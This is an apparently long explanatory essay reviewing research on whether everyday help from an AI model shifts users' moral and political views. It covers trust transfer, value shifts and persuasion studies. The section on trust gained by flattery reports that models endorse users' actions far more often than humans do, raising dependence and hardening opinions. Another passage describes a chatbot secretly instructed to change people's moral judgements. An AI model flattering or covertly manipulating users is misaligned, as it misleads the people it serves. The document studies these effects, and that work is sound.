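A good deed can also make people behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. In an experiment by Monin and Miller, people who had just been given the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. They may have worried less about appearing prejudiced because they had already shown that they weren't. Some attempts to repeat other licensing experiments have found no effect, so it is unclear how common moral licensing is.

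The same belief about oneself can lead to either consistency or licensing. If the woman's vegetarian dinners convince her that she cares about animals, she might start buying free-range eggs to live up to that belief. Or she might feel that she has done her share and stop giving to the animal shelter. If some people respond one way and some the other, the changes could cancel out, which may partly explain why the average effect on environmental behaviour is so small.

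All of this research starts from acts with an obvious moral point, such as recycling, which people already know is good for the environment. Someone who chooses a lamp has much less to be consistent with and no reason to feel virtuous.

### What a habit says about a person

The woman's furniture is the example least likely to change how she sees herself. She did choose it, and a visitor might infer something about her from it, but she would probably conclude only that she likes a bright room. For pale wood to affect her politics, she would have to see it as the choice of a certain kind of person, such as somebody who rejects extravagance.

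Her cooking could more easily affect her moral views, because many people see eating meat as a moral question. But the assistant recommended lentils because they are cheap, so she has a complete explanation for the habit, just as the severely warned children knew why they had left the toy alone. Her explanation might weaken with time. If she gets a pay rise and keeps cooking lentils, she may start to wonder why. She might suppose that she doesn't really like eating animals, or she might suppose that she likes lentils, which has no bearing on her politics.

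The emails are more personal, since people care about being kind. While the assistant drafts them, she can attribute their warmth to the assistant. Once she writes that way without help, as people in the writing experiments sometimes did, she may come to see the warmth as her own and conclude that she is kinder than she had realised.

If a woman comes to think of herself as kind, it isn't obvious which way that would move her opinion on prison sentences. She might think first of the prisoner, or of the family he burgled.

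## Whether trust earned on small matters carries over to large ones

Liking, consistency and self-image could each change the woman's politics only through a new taste, belief or habit, but trust could do so without one. If the assistant's recipes keep turning out well, she may decide that it gives good advice in general and ask it whether prison sentences are too long. Its answer could then change her view of prisons even if she no longer likes lentils.

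Strictly speaking, this wouldn't be spillover, because the assistant would have addressed prisons directly. But the recipes would still be part of the cause if, without them, she wouldn't have asked the question or wouldn't have believed the answer.

Asking and believing are separate steps, and everyday help could affect either. Let *p* be the share of users who ask the assistant about prisons, and *e* the average effect of its answer on those who ask. If good everyday help raises these from *p*₀ and *e*₀ to *p*₁ and *e*₁, the average opinion across all users shifts by

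$$p_1e_1 - p_0e_0$$

Suppose the share of people who ask the assistant rises from 10% to 15%, and the effect of its answer on those who ask rises from 0.20 to 0.22 SD. The average opinion across everyone then shifts by an extra 0.013 SD. About three-quarters of that extra shift comes from more people asking, and would occur even if nobody found the assistant more believable than before.

### Why people ask and why they believe

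People may ask an assistant about politics without trusting it much. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust (a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone) from reliance (acting on their advice). Asking a question may require neither. Participants in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) kept going back to chatbots that made mistakes, because using them made people feel more capable. Some rejected the idea that an AI could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The woman might ask about prisons just because the assistant is already open on her phone.

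Whether someone who trusts an assistant's recipes also believes its answer about prisons depends largely on what she thinks the assistant is good at. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which drew on experiments with over 1,100 people, identifies a person's prior belief about whether an adviser suits the task as a key influence on how receptive they are. A good stew is evidence that the assistant knows about cooking, weaker evidence that it knows whether long prison sentences prevent crime, and hardly any evidence that it knows what a burglar deserves. She can also check the recipe by tasting the stew, but nothing in her daily life will show her if the answer about prisons was wrong.

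### From politics to shapes

The best-known experiments on carry-over tested the opposite direction, from politics to a trivial task. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule separated the two, so participants could only guess. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four supposed participants, which were computer programs.

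Two of the four sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other two on 20%. In each pair, one source sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, the rate expected by chance. Participants then sorted more shapes, knowing that accuracy could earn them a bonus, and each time chose which of two sources to consult. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

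| Source | Chosen in experiment 1 | Chosen in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the participant's politics, good at shapes | 33% | 33% |
| Shared the participant's politics, guessing | 30% | 27% |
| Opposed the participant's politics, good at shapes | 24% | 23% |
| Opposed the participant's politics, guessing | 13% | 18% |

In the first experiment, people reliably preferred the like-minded guesser to the accurate source who disagreed with them. In the second, this preference was weaker and could have been due to chance. In both, they rated the like-minded guesser as better at shapes. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone good in one respect is good in others.

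Political agreement seems to have skewed people's choice of whom to consult more than their decisions about whom to believe. When a source they had chosen disagreed with them about a shape, people changed their answer 58% of the time if the source was accurate but politically opposed to them, and 57% of the time if it was like-minded but only guessing. In the second experiment, the figures were 52% and 45%. Overall, though, like-minded sources had more influence.

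Only participants who could reliably tell which sources shared their politics went on to the second stage (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second). The results therefore apply to people who had noticed the political agreement, and may overstate its effect on everyone else.

For the woman, the influence would have to spread from shapes to politics. Marks and colleagues checked part of this by testing whether people felt more similar to sources who were good at shapes, and overall they did not. Among the like-minded sources, people rated the accurate one as slightly more similar to themselves (81 against 77 out of 100 in the first experiment), but skill at shapes did not make a political opponent seem more similar. Nobody asked the sources for political advice, so the experiments can't show whether skill at shapes would have made their political advice more persuasive.

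### Testing the reverse direction

The closest test with human sources took place on social media. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators between August and December 2024. They randomly varied whether a participant's recommended creators posted mostly about politics, mostly about other things, or never about politics.

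Participants found the mostly apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy than political ones, and each political video from the mostly apolitical creators had a larger effect. Gizmodo's *Non-Political Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audiences' Politics, Study Finds* puts their influence at about three times that of political creators. We would expect this if people who enjoy someone's cooking videos become more willing to listen to them about politics.

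But the creators in each group were different people, who may have differed in charm or skill as well as in how often they discussed politics. The figure also measures the effect per video, so if the first few political videos have most of the effect, creators who post only a few will look more persuasive even if nobody trusts them more. Showing participants the same creator's political video after different amounts of good apolitical content would avoid both problems.

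People who followed the wholly non-political creators became more conservative, although the creators were progressive-minded. Chmel and colleagues suggest this happened because left-leaning participants were spending more time on social media while right-wing content was increasing there. If so, the non-political content changed people's politics only by exposing them to other people's political content. An assistant that suggests recipes doesn't usually show users other people's opinions alongside them.

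Trusted creators may also lose that trust by talking about politics. *Unexpected Voices*, which examines cultural figures on Instagram during the Israel–Hamas war, concludes that becoming political extended their reach but weakened the sense of personal connection that had made them influential.

The nearest test with AI sources concerns factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When the researchers looked for pairs that would change people's minds, they found many, and could predict them from the wording of the questions. People evidently generalise from one answer to another when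 they see a connection, much as they do with attitudes.

An earlier robot experiment, reported in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), found a broader effect. Watching a robot succeed or fail at one task changed people's trust in it on other tasks, though less so for tasks of a different kind. None of these tasks called for a moral judgement. Both experiments also gave people only a brief look at the machine's performance, whereas the woman has months of good dinners to judge by.

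### Trust that grows with use

Regular use seems to make people think better of an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about relationship topics, including setting boundaries and repairing strained friendships. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that had no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

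In all three groups, participants rated the model as more competent, more useful and closer to them with each session. Their willingness to take its advice also rose, but more slowly, by about 0.08 points a day compared with 0.14 for their competence ratings.

Personalisation added little to this growth, since closeness, competence and usefulness rose about as fast with the model that had no information about the user. On the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised models, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. They may have found it presumptuous for a stranger to know so much about them. But the model that used earlier conversations had none to draw on that first day, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off by changing how it wrote. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the model with the questionnaire profile.

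The study offers some evidence about the first step, asking. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. They also found it more acceptable than before to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But no group was assigned to go without a chatbot for the week, so Akbulut and colleagues can't rule out that answering the same questions repeatedly affected participants' answers. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

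All of this growth occurred within a single topic. The closest thing to a test of transfer was a final task in which participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. Those who had talked with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 SD), but this result was exploratory. The task also tested transfer from personal matters to a trivial one, and it couldn't show the effect of a week of good advice because everyone had received advice.

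*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system despite recognising its imperfections. But they used it for the work they knew best, so they could presumably see where it went wrong.

### Trust gained by flattery

An assistant might also gain trust by telling people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with a model about a quarrel from their own lives, and the model either took their side or told them they had been wrong.

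Participants who were told they were right became more convinced of it and less willing to make amends. On seven-point scales, their trust in the model's ability was 0.43 points higher and their trust in its integrity 0.45 points higher, and they were more inclined to consult it again about similar problems. Flattery therefore appears to affect both steps. However, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, so some of the difference may come from people trusting a model less after it criticised them.

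Trust earned this way may be hard to use for changing someone's mind. If the woman trusts the assistant because it agrees with her, it might lose her trust by disagreeing with her to change her view of prisons. Flattery would be more likely to harden the opinions she already has.

Another of the experiments suggests people needn't trust an adviser to be influenced by it. Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies and said that either a person or an AI had written them. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply as worse, but the reply influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. The supposed source also made no difference to the conspiracy believers in Boissin and colleagues' study. Asking people how much they trust an assistant is therefore a poor way to predict how much its answers will sway them.

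### When trust fails to carry over

Agreeing with a source on one subject doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive on another, though disagreeing can make it less persuasive. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2025) reports survey experiments with roughly 6,500 people. Some read a politician's argument for joining a Pacific trade agreement, and others read the same argument along with the politician's statement on abortion.

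When the politician argued for joining the trade agreement, support for joining was 13 percentage points lower among people who disagreed with the politician about abortion than among those who had seen only the trade argument. When the politician opposed the agreement, disagreement about abortion made people over 20 points more likely to support it. The effect disappeared when the abortion and trade messages came from different sources, so it depended on what people thought of the politician. It remained when Bonomi described the source as non-partisan, which suggests that people weren't only using the politician's position on abortion to guess the politician's party.

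People who agreed with the statement on abortion were no more persuaded about trade. The economic message, whose subject was less morally charged, also had no detectable effect on views about abortion. Both results count against the idea that good advice on recipes would make the woman readier to accept advice on prisons. But a single paragraph about a trade deal gives a source little chance to earn trust, and agreeing with someone is different from having benefited from their advice.

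A short message saying that an assistant is politically biased can also weaken its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without any message about bias, the conversation lowered belief in the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT and its maker's chief executive leaned towards the opposing party. These people also wrote more and argued back more.

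People's prior trust in AI made no detectable difference to this result. The woman's trust in the assistant might therefore do little to preserve its influence on her politics if she suspected it of taking sides. Even so, the conversations kept nearly three-quarters of their effect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning didn't mention political parties. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced AI's effect on their political attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. People seem able to keep trusting an assistant in general while becoming more careful about what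 it tells them on a political issue.

Not every warning works. A general notice that AI may be biased despite its developers' efforts made no difference in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, and warnings about the opinionated writing assistants also failed. People may be more wary of an adviser that is trying to persuade them than of one that is merely imperfect. They may also find it easier to resist an argument in a conversation than a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

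Noticing a chatbot's bias for oneself may not prevent it from having an influence either. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington study in which 299 Republicans and Democrats used politically biased versions of ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, the bias still influenced people who were aware of it. But the people who noticed the bias weren't randomly selected, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

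### Varying the quality of everyday help

To test this route properly, researchers would have to randomly vary how good the everyday help is and then have the assistant advise on a moral question. For several weeks, some participants might get recipes and shopping advice from an excellent assistant, and others from a mediocre one. Both versions should be equally friendly and equally ready to agree, so that the experiment doesn't also test warmth or flattery, and neither should mention anything moral or political during those weeks.

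To measure whether people turn to the assistant for moral advice, the researchers could then give everyone a moral question and let them choose between the assistant, a search engine and a friend. To measure whether people believe the assistant's advice, they would have to show it to everyone, including those who would never have asked for it. If they showed it only to people who asked, the two groups might no longer be comparable, because receiving good recipes could have changed who asked. They should also randomly vary which side the advice takes, so that it contradicts some participants' views.

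Some participants should receive the same moral advice from an assistant they have never used. If good recipes also made that advice more persuasive, the recipes would have raised people's confidence in AI generally, or just put them in a better mood. Others should receive no moral advice, to show whether the everyday help alone changed their views.

How much the woman should trust the assistant also depends on which moral question she asks. She could ask whether longer prison sentences reduce reoffending, or whether burglars deserve them. An assistant that has been right about many practical things may well be right about reoffending, so it would be fairly sensible for her to give its answer to that question more weight. Its record on recipes gives her no such reason to accept its view of what burglars deserve.

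## Whether everyday advice changes the values people judge by

When the woman asks how to word a note to her landlord about a broken boiler, the assistant might mention her rights as a tenant or the benefits of staying on good terms with him. Both points are sensible, but even if the assistant leaves the decision to her, the one it raises first or discusses longer may stay in her mind. If she reads about prison sentences an hour later, she may then think more about what people are entitled to, or about how they get along, than she otherwise would have.

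This could happen without her acquiring a new taste, and whether or not she trusts the assistant. The advice only has to make some values more prominent than others for long enough to affect her judgement about something else. Three groups of researchers have tested parts of this by measuring people's values or moral views after conversations with an assistant. Their experiments come closer than most to testing whether ordinary advice can change moral and political views, but all of them started from a moral or personal conflict rather than an everyday request, such as help choosing a lamp or a recipe.

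### Personal and social values

A newer version of Schwartz's circle has 19 narrow values in four groups. Openness to change (independence, novelty and pleasure) and self-enhancement (achievement and power) have a "personal focus", because they concern how people pursue their own interests. Conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) have a "social focus". In the note to the landlord, insisting on her rights is closer to the personal focus, and keeping the peace to the social focus.

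Rahman and colleagues measured this balance with a questionnaire of 57 short descriptions of people. Participants rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The researchers split the questionnaire into three parts of 19 descriptions, so that nobody had to answer the same question twice, and scored each part like this:

$$\text{personal focus} = \text{average personal rating} - \text{average social rating}$$

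Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal descriptions and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4. Before anyone had used an assistant, the experiment's four groups had average scores between −0.47 and −0.29, so participants already rated social values slightly higher than personal ones.

### Talking over a dilemma

Of the 200 participants, 150 discussed the second of their three dilemmas with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers presented each model as a "thinking partner" and told it to help people reason without recommending anything. Their instructions named no values. One dilemma was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from the younger sibling he looked after.

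Every conversation opened with the same prewritten question about the main things to weigh. Participants then wrote whatever they liked, and afterwards composed their advice without help. They shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points relative to the control group, and most of this shift came from self-enhancement. They described themselves as more like people who value success and influence, but not as caring much less about others.

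The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble someone, so part of the shift may be a change in how they saw themselves. A similar change occurred when people's self-descriptions moved towards a chatbot's personality.

All three models shifted people in nearly the same direction. Each model also gave very similar replies to different people with the same dilemma, even though those people's messages varied a good deal. This fits the idea that an assistant affects values by raising the same considerations with everyone. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a leaning towards the individualistic values of Western countries, which earlier tests had found in their answers. However, the researchers analysed the conversations' wording and general meaning, not which values the models brought up. People who reused more of the assistant's words didn't shift further, and neither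 did people who rated the assistant more highly.

The control group read a passage that only restated the considerations already in the dilemma, while the live assistants were free to raise new ones. The effect could therefore have come from those new considerations, from the back-and-forth of conversation, or from the extra time people spent thinking, since the conversations made that stage about four minutes longer. Asking some people to read a transcript of somebody else's conversation for the same length of time would help separate these explanations. Because no group went without AI, the experiment also can't show what effect the fixed passage had.

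### How quickly the shift faded

The gap between the assistant groups and the control group had almost closed by the third dilemma, mostly because the assistant groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group rose by 0.11. All the groups were then a little more focused on personal values than when they started. Giving advice on several such dilemmas in a row may by itself increase that focus.

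The researchers could also have missed a small remaining effect, such as 0.1 or 0.2 SD. With 50 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points (0.44 SD) or more. But the third questionnaire came only minutes after the conversation, so the main effect faded very quickly.

Values can stay changed for longer when someone sets out to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others, which still had a detectable effect four weeks later. In exercises like that, people are given a value and asked to think about why it matters, which doesn't happen when an assistant only helps someone think through a job offer.

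Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence among assistant users in which values they ranked highest or in the advice they wrote. This is compatible with an assistant pushing everyone towards the same values, because people can all shift in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before. By the third dilemma, people in the assistant groups did differ less from one another, relative to the control group, in how strongly they put some values ahead of others. About half of that relative narrowing came from the control group becoming more varied.

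The experiment did not measure political views. If the woman filled in a postal ballot straight after talking over a job offer, the shift might affect her vote, but nobody has tested whether it would, or in which direction. Temporarily valuing success more wouldn't obviously lead her to favour longer or shorter prison sentences.

### Separating rules from outcomes

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's moral outlook much more directly. They gave one version of GPT-4o rule-based ("deontological") principles, which hold that some acts are wrong however much good they do. They gave another outcome-based ("utilitarian") principles, which hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

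Their measure uses dilemmas like the "crying baby" case, which *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes. Townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them if they find them, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. Respondents judge whether it is appropriate to smother the baby. A single answer can't show whether someone who says no is following a rule against killing or giving little weight to the number of lives saved.

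Conway and Gawronski (2013) dealt with this in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* by using process dissociation, a method from memory research. They gave each dilemma a second version in which the harm achieves much less. In the crying baby case, for example, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Both kinds of morality oppose killing the baby in this version, so researchers can learn more from people's answers to the two versions together than from either alone.

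The method treats a person as judging by outcomes in some share of cases, *U*. In those cases they reject the harm when it does too little good and accept it when it saves enough lives. In the remaining cases they reject the harm in either version with probability *D*, the rule-based score. If the person rejects a share *R*₁ of the harms that both moralities oppose, and a share *R*₂ of the harms on which the two conflict, then

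$$R_1 = U + (1-U)D \qquad R_2 = (1-U)D$$

and therefore

$$U = R_1 - R_2 \qquad D = \frac{R_2}{1-U}$$

Suppose a man rejects 8 of the 10 harms that are wrong under both moralities, and 4 of the 10 on which they conflict. His outcome-based score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and his rule-based score is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.67. If a conversation then led him to reject one more harm of each kind, his outcome-based score would still be 0.4, but his rule-based score would rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. The rule-based score can't be calculated for someone whose answers always match outcome-based morality, because their outcome-based score is 1 and the formula then divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues left out the few people who answered this way.

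The man's answers are fairly typical. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, people rejected 76% of the harms that both moralities oppose and 43% of those on which they conflict. The study also found both scores far too unreliable for comparing one person with another. This unreliability matters less when comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups, where random error usually makes a difference harder to find.

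The scores also describe people's answers more than their beliefs. For example, a person may refuse to smother the baby because they doubt that doing so would save anyone. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling the scores tendencies to reject harm and to maximise outcomes, because an answer can fit a principle without being based on it.

### Two weeks after discussing the dilemmas

In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two assistants, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. In the table, zero is roughly the average across all participants and sessions.

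| Assistant | Score | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each assistant raised the score that matched its principles and had no reliable effect on the other score. After two weeks, about 72% of the rule-based shift and 81% of the outcome-based shift remained. The two groups then differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their rule-based scores and 0.73 in their outcome-based scores. These effects were much more durable than those Rahman and colleagues found.

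But the researchers used the same 20 dilemmas for the conversations and the measurement. Someone who had decided with the assistant's help that smothering the baby is wrong could remember that conclusion two weeks later and repeat it. The experiment therefore shows that people kept many of the moral judgements they had reached with an assistant. To show that their general approach to moral questions had changed, the researchers would have needed dilemmas that nobody had discussed. Another 34 people dropped out before the end, and they may have responded differently.

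### Testing the claim about policies

The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues also asked about public policy. This time, a randomly chosen group of the 274 American participants judged the dilemmas without an assistant. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with each of 11 proposed policies and how likely they would be to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, the death penalty and gun restrictions.

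The rule-based assistant raised people's rule-based scores by 0.77 SD compared with the control group, and the outcome-based assistant raised outcome-based scores by 0.67 SD. According to Lyu and colleagues, the rise in rule-based scores lowered people's agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The outcome-based assistant had no such effect on any policy. The researchers had predicted this difference and argue that a person who thinks about rules will avoid approving anything that might be wrong, while people who think about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes would be.

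If the claim is right, it is the best example so far of an assistant changing political views it never mentioned. Lyu and colleagues stress that the assistants did not try to persuade anyone about the policies, but the assistants may have discussed some of the same subjects. Conway and Gawronski's original set of dilemmas includes one on abortion, one on vaccine policy and one on torturing a person to stop a bomb. *Why People with More Emotion Regulation Difficulties Made a More Deontological Judgment* used the abortion and vaccine dilemmas. If the assistants discussed these dilemmas, the policies on abortion, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists were not new subjects. The estimated effects on agreement were largest for abortion (−0.52 points) and vaccination (−0.44 points).

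The abortion dilemma is also a poor measure of moral outlook. Its second version is supposed to describe an act that both kinds of morality oppose, but 78.5% of participants in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* thought the abortion was appropriate. A person's answer may mostly reflect their opinion on abortion, one of the policy views the score is then used to explain.

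A bigger problem is that the policy results come from a mediation analysis. This is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, which in this case is the rule-based score. It multiplies two numbers. The first is the effect of the assistant on the score, a rise of 0.63 points over the control group. The second is the relationship between the score and the policy view, among people in the same group and with the same outcome-based score. The result for abortion implies that each extra point on the rule-based score went with about 0.83 points less support for abortion rights:

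$$0.63 \times (-0.83) \approx -0.52$$

Random assignment supports only the first number. Nobody assigned people's rule-based scores at random, so the second is an ordinary correlation. A devout woman might refuse to kill anyone in the dilemmas and also oppose abortion, both because of her religion. An assistant could persuade her to reject more of the harms without affecting her opinion on abortion. The analysis would still show an indirect effect, because it is calculated as if the higher score made her oppose abortion as much as other people with high scores do.

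Another reason for doubt is that people with higher rule-based scores were less favourable to all 11 policies, including ones that appeal to opposite political sides, such as abortion rights and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for leaving things as they are. But people get a high rule-based score by saying that acts are not appropriate, and every policy was a proposal they could reject, so someone who tends to say no would score high on the first task and low on the second. Including some proposals to keep existing laws would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

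The simplest test is the total effect, the difference in policy ratings between people who had talked with an assistant and people who hadn't. Random assignment makes that comparison trustworthy without assumptions about the causal steps in between. An indirect effect can't replace it, because the analysis could produce an indirect effect of −0.52 even if both groups rated every policy identically, as long as other parts of the calculation cancelled it out. Lyu and colleagues report the indirect effects in their article and leave the full results to a supplement. The indirect effects alone don't show that the conversations changed people's views on policy.

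People also rated the policies in the same session as the dilemmas. Only the first experiment had a two-week follow-up, and it didn't ask about policy, so any effect on policy views might have faded as quickly as the shift in values did.

### Five-minute conversations about wrongdoing

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong considered eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved on nine-point scales, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the participant's judgement. For the other four, the chatbot discussed something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred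 cats or dogs.

When participants had judged an act harshly, the chatbot argued for leniency, and their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 two weeks later. When they had judged an act mildly, the chatbot argued for a harsher judgment. Among the 26 people who had both kinds of conversation and returned for the follow-up, the average rating for these acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67 at the follow-up.

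The chatbot therefore always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using acts that people had judged harshly but not discussed. Ratings of those acts held steady over the five minutes, so the conversations did have an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, those ratings fell too, while ratings of the discussed acts barely changed. Some of the apparently lasting change would probably have happened without the chatbot.

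The punishment ratings test whether influence on judgments of how wrong an act was spreads to a closely related judgment, what should happen to the person who did it. Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence on punishment was limited and inconsistent, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. But punishment ratings moved about half as much as immorality ratings. Among those same 26 people, arguments for strictness raised immorality ratings by 1.25 points and punishment ratings by 0.71, while arguments for leniency lowered them by 0.39 and 0.17. With so few people, the experiment can't distinguish a spillover of that size from none.

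Of the conversations in these three studies, those about cats and dogs come closest to trivial use of an assistant. Moral judgements barely changed, from 5.58 before the conversations to 5.55 after, so simply chatting with an assistant probably doesn't make people much more lenient or strict on average. But the chatbot wasn't trying to make anyone prefer cats, and nobody measured whether it did, so there may have been no change in taste to spread to moral views.

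### How close these conflicts are to everyday advice

Moral dilemmas are very different from everyday choices such as which recipe to use. In a discussion of these dilemmas that Conway opened in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Guy Kahane comments that the ones people care about go far beyond sacrificing one person to save several. Deciding whether to smother a baby forces a person to choose between values, and an assistant that argues for one side gives them reasons they could use again. Someone choosing between two lamps can compare price and brightness without considering what they owe to anybody.

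The dilemmas that Rahman and colleagues used are much closer to ordinary life, since real people had posted them online to ask for advice. But the researchers chose three in which personal and social values clearly conflicted. Advice about a lamp would probably make either kind of value less prominent than advice about leaving a partner behind for a better job would, and even the effect of advice on the dilemmas had largely faded by the next task.

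An assistant can bring values into a small decision through the reasons it gives. It might recommend a lamp by saying that it will impress visitors, or that the factory treats its workers well. An experiment would need to vary the lamp and the reason separately to find out which affected the buyer's other views.

Many everyday requests involve other people. A user might ask how to turn down an invitation, whether to complain about a noisy neighbour, or how firmly to write to her landlord. Each of these is partly a question about how to treat someone, though they come up so often that they seem trivial. If everyday advice does affect the values she judges by, it is more likely to do so through requests like these than through questions about which lamp to buy.

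## Whether small influences add up with repeated use

The woman asks the assistant for help most days. If one reply about her landlord shifts her politics by an amount too small to measure, two hundred replies might shift them noticeably. Or each shift might fade before the next, leaving her roughly where she started. A single conversation has seldom had much lasting effect on views the assistant didn't discuss, so any large change would probably have to build up over many conversations.

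### Accumulation and decay

Suppose each exposure shifts an attitude by the same amount, *e*, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift, *r*, survives until the next exposure. After the first exposure the total is *e*. After the second it is *e* plus what remains of the first, which is *er*. After *n* exposures the total is

$$T_n = e(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If *r* is less than 1, the total levels off at *e*/(1 − *r*). By then, people forget as much between exposures as each new exposure adds. The table shows the total, in standard deviations, when each exposure adds 0.01 SD.

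| Share surviving to the next exposure | After 10 exposures | After 50 | After 250 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | None |

If half of the shift lasts until the next exposure, 250 exposures have no more effect than ten, but if 99% lasts, the same tiny effect eventually becomes very large. Frequent use also matters, because someone who consults an assistant every day has less time to forget between conversations than someone who consults it once a month.

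The formula probably overstates how much small influences add up. The tenth warm description of pale wood is likely to add less than the first, and liking can even fall after too many repetitions. The influences also have to point in the same direction. If the assistant praises a plain table in March and a velvet sofa in June, the two effects may partly cancel. But some of a shift might never fade, especially if the person acts on it. Someone who joins a tenants' group after a conversation about her rights will keep hearing about those rights from its members.

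### How much one conversation does

The best evidence on how far a conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's views, and how much of the shift lasts, comes from experiments in which the chatbot openly argues for a political position. These experiments provide a benchmark, but they measure direct influence, so they can't show whether influence on tastes spreads to political views.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model argued for an assigned position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

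Talking with GPT-4.5 moved opinions 10.5 points more than having no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them 6.9 points. With GPT-4o, conversation moved opinions 2.9 points more than a written message did.

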